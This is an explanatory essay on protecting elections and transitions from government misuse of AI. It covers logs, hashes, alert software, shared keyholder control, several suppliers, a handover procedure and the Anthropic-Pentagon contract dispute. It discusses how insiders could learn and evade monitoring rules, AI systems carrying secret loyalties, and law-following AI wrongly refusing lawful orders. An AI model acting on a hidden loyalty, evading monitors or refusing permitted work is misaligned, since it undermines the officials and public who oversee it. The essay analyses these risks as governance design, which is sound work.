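Forethought wants the US government to log its use of AI comprehensively and to treat the logs as federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. A useful log would show who gave each order, which version of the system received it and what the system did.

An incumbent could still delete the logs illegally, so someone else needs a way to notice. An agency could compute a hash of each day's log and send it to a court and to both parties' leaders in the legislature. The hash would reveal nothing about the log's contents, but if anyone later changed an entry, the log would no longer match the hash. Hashes wouldn't expose orders that nobody logged.

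Nobody has time to read millions of entries, so Forethought also proposes that software report suspicious AI behavior to an oversight body. It suggests congressional committees or a body like the FISA court, which secretly reviews requests for foreign intelligence surveillance. An order to collect the phone records of opposition candidates, for example, would trigger an alert.

False alarms could make such a system useless. Suppose agencies' AI takes a million actions a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand. A committee whose staff can investigate 50 alerts a day would receive about 1,000 false ones and would probably miss a real one. If the software wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, the staff could investigate all ten or so, but software that flags fewer actions might also overlook more abuse. Peterson's warning that insiders can learn fixed rules applies here too, so officials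 shouldn't be able to test orders against the software in advance.

People can report abuses that software misses. Forethought wants to reform the rules for national security whistleblowers, especially to let them speak to Congress. In 2019 an intelligence official complained about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent and passed it to the acting director of national intelligence, who by law had seven days to send it to Congress but withheld it for about a month. A direct route to Congress would have avoided that delay. But if AI replaces most of an agency's staff, few people will be left to blow the whistle, so the law should also protect employees of the companies that supply the AI.

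### Several suppliers and shared control of military AI

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. If each supplier has an independent 5% chance of delivering a system with a secret loyalty, buying from three raises the chance of at least one bad system from 5% to 14%. But the chance that all three are bad is 1 in 8,000, so if one is bad, the others could probably help stop a coup. This protection disappears if all three suppliers build on the same underlying model.

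Under shared control, several people, called keyholders, have to approve certain orders. The table uses made-up numbers. In it, a leader has a 30% chance of getting each keyholder to approve an illegal order, independent of the others, and each keyholder has a 90% chance of being reachable in time for a lawful one.

| Approvals needed | Illegal order succeeds | Enough keyholders are reachable for a lawful order |
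|---|---|---|
| One keyholder, who must approve | 30% | 90% |
| Any three of five | 16% | 99% |
| All five | 0.2% | 59% |

Requiring approval from three of five keyholders is safer and more reliable than relying on one person. Requiring all five would stop nearly every illegal order but would also block many lawful ones. The protection depends on the keyholders being independent. If the leader appoints all five for their loyalty, she may be able to persuade them as easily as one.

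Forethought also suggests geofencing, or building weapons that work only in certain places. An army could let one person command drones abroad but require three keys to use them in its own capital.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also write limits into its contracts. The AI company Anthropic did so, which led to a legal dispute with the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War.

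American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the company's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these limits and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

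In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

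Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with it. On March 3 Hegseth formally labeled the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., September 25 |
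|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| What the law covers | Sabotage by an adversary | Anyone who could manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it, which violated the First Amendment | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | It can't access, change or shut down a model that the military is using | It shapes each new version through training |

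The rulings conflict more over the government's motives than over the statutes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with how the California court read the narrower law. But Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic. She cited a senior Pentagon official's email as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. In the email, sent on March 4, a day after the designation, the official wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

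On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling upholding the designation gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Unless it does, the designation remains in force.

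### Whether a supplier should constrain an elected government

The main argument for the government is that voters choose the president but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when it depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. One Pentagon official said Anthropic had offered to make exceptions to its limits if the military called for permission in real time, which could be unworkable in combat. A supplier with the power to refuse an incumbent president could also use it against her lawful successor, perhaps for worse reasons than Anthropic's.

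Anthropic's defenders answer that the Pentagon could have bought AI elsewhere. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. Lawfare argued that the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to end a contract. Terms that allow "all lawful uses" also protect citizens only as well as the law does, and the executive usually decides first what is lawful.

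Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a law against foreign espionage into a way to coerce contractors.

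Limits set by a supplier are a weak protection for elections. Neither of Anthropic's limits mentioned elections, although one covered mass surveillance, which could help an incumbent suppress protests. Anthropic couldn't enforce its limits, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. But if an incumbent can punish any supplier that refuses her terms, she may be left with only suppliers that accept everything, and buying from several of them would protect nobody.

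A legislature could settle much of this dispute by writing the limits itself. Elected representatives would then set the limits instead of a company, and the limits would bind every supplier. Companies should still be free to turn down work, and governments should be free to stop buying from them, without either punishing the other.

### A handover procedure

A defeated incumbent could obey all these rules and still leave her successor without working passwords. This illustrative procedure, set to the American calendar, would make that harder:

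1. **Inventory, six months before the election.** Each agency lists its AI systems, what data they can reach and who can change their instructions. Secret systems go on a classified list that both parties' leaders in Congress can read. Auditors compare the lists with invoices to find anything missing.
2. **Freeze, from election day.** Agencies deploy no new AI for policing, military, election or record-keeping work, and don't change the instructions of existing systems. Urgent security fixes need approval from a career official and an outside auditor.
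3. **Preserved logs, from election day.** Every night the National Archives receives a copy that nobody in the White House can delete.
4. **Briefing, within a week of the result.** Career officials tell the successor's team what the systems can do, including the secret ones.
5. **New credentials, at noon on inauguration day.** All existing passwords and keys for sensitive systems expire. A nonpartisan technical office gives new ones to people named by the new president, after rehearsing the switch so that essential services keep running.

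The freeze should start no matter who wins the election. If it started only when the incumbent lost, she would have another reason to deny her defeat. The freeze would end early if officials confirmed her re-election.

Automatic expiry helps to solve the commitment problem because nobody has to take the AI away from an incumbent who refuses to leave. To keep using it, she would need someone to renew her access, and that person would knowingly be breaking the law. But if two people both claimed to have won, the technical office would have to decide who gets the credentials. It could apply the compromise suggested earlier for government AI and renew access only for routine services until the dispute was settled.

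American law already contains parts of this procedure, though Congress did not write its transition laws with AI in mind.

| Step | Closest existing rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Agencies publish lists of their AI uses and prepare briefing material before the election | The public lists leave out intelligence and most military uses |
| Freeze | None | The president keeps full powers until noon on January 20 |
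| Preserved logs | The Presidential Records Act makes a president's official records public property | A clear rule that AI logs count, and stronger enforcement |
| Briefing | The president-elect receives a classified summary of threats and covert operations | A duty to disclose AI capabilities |
| Credentials | The Constitution ends the president's term at noon on January 20 | Access that expires automatically |

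The briefings have started late before. In 2020 the head of the General Services Administration, a Trump appointee, did not release transition support to Joe Biden's team until November 23, more than two weeks after news organizations called the race. Congress changed the law in 2022. Now, if more than one candidate has not conceded five days after the election, each gets support until the winner is clear. But the successor can also cause delays. In 2024 Trump's team took three weeks after the election to sign the agreement it needed before agencies would brief it.

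Laws on White House records have been hard to enforce. On January 19, 1989, Ronald Reagan's last full day in office, a federal judge stopped White House staff from erasing backup tapes of their email after a research group sued. Two years later, an appeals court ruled that judges could not review how a president keeps records under the Presidential Records Act. Copying logs to a site outside the White House every night is therefore much safer than relying on a legal duty to preserve them.

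Australia offers a better model for the freeze. Its ministers avoid major decisions, appointments and contracts from the dissolution of the lower house until the election result is clear or a new government takes office. This is a convention, not a law, so it depends on ministers' willingness to follow it.

### Which measures weaken which reasons to refuse

The table matches each measure to the condition for refusal that it mainly weakens, and to the people who could undo it.

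| Measure | Condition it weakens | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on partisan use | The AI would pass to a successor she fears | The legislature, or officials who don't enforce it |
| Law-following AI | It works without people who could refuse | Whoever can retrain or replace the model |
| Logs as public records | Its use is secret | Officials who switch off logging |
| Automatic alerts | Its use is secret | Whoever sets the criteria, or overseers who ignore the alerts |
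| Protected whistleblowing | Its use is secret | The legislature, or a leader who punishes people faster than courts can help them |
| Several suppliers | Her rivals lack the technology | Officials who choose or blacklist suppliers |
| Shared control of military AI | It works without people who could refuse | Whoever appoints the keyholders |
| Handover procedure | Its use is secret | The legislature, or the offices that hold the lists and credentials |

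Having several suppliers weakens the first condition only if opposition parties can buy similar AI. No measure in the table would much help an incumbent who believes she will never return to office, although a ban on partisan use would make the next election fairer for her party.

Logs can give an incumbent who has already misused AI more reason to stay in office, because she has more to fear if they prove the misuse. A government should therefore start keeping logs well before anyone has used its AI to commit a serious abuse.

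A leader can undo some of these measures more easily than others. She might replace a model or a keyholder within days. She would find it much harder to take back hashes that a court and the opposition already hold, or to renew expired credentials without help. A government that could adopt only a few measures should probably start with shared hashes and expiring credentials.

### Costs in speed, secrecy and readiness

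These measures would slow the government down. Missile defenses may have only seconds to react, so they couldn't wait for three keyholders to approve each shot. A legislature could exempt systems that defend against attacks from abroad and apply the strictest rules to AI that can act against people at home. The country would then lose little readiness for a foreign war, but more for a terrorist attack or an invasion.

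Forethought accepts that some rules may slow the adoption of AI, and that a democracy also has to survive competition from other countries. It therefore prefers safeguards that barely limit what the AI can do. For example, copying an army's logs every night would hardly affect its operations, but the army might lose time and money making three suppliers' systems work together.

Oversight also makes legitimate secrets harder to keep. Under the earlier made-up figures, telling 20 more people about a program creates a roughly one-in-three chance that one of them leaks it within a year. Overseers could reduce this risk by holding only hashes of the logs until an alert justifies reading them.

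Law-following AI would sometimes refuse lawful orders. If an agency gave its AI 100,000 lawful orders a day and the AI refused one in a thousand, staff would have to deal with 100 mistaken refusals daily. The agency would want a way to override them, and a leader could use the same override to make the AI follow illegal orders. Requiring someone outside the leader's control to approve each override would prevent this, but that person might start approving everything. Rozenshtein has the same worry about rules that require a human to check an AI's decisions.

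### Accepting limits before anyone knows who will win

Presidents have little reason to sign such limits. Rozenshtein notes that they can veto restrictions on their own power, and that both parties want a strong presidency when they hold it. Forethought sees an opportunity to add the limits to the annual defense and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass anyway. Congress can sometimes override a veto of such a bill, as it did on January 1, 2021, after Trump had lost the election and vetoed that year's defense bill.

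Lawmakers could also delay a law's start date. When Congress proposed a two-term limit for presidents in 1947, it exempted the sitting president, Harry Truman. A law on government AI passed in 2027 could similarly take effect in January 2029, after the next presidential election. The sitting president would lose nothing by signing it, and neither party would know whether the law would restrain its own president or the other party's. However, the law would not protect the 2028 election.

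Forethought similarly argues that even powerful leaders have good reason to support protections against AI-enabled coups as long as they don't know who would be in a position to stage one. It calls this uncertainty the veil of ignorance. Forethought admits that a leader could later remove many of the protections, but thinks she may never consider seizing power unless she sees a clear opportunity.

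This argument works only while the outcome is uncertain. As with political insurance, a party that becomes confident its AI will keep it in office no longer wants the protection, and the other party won't have the power to impose it.
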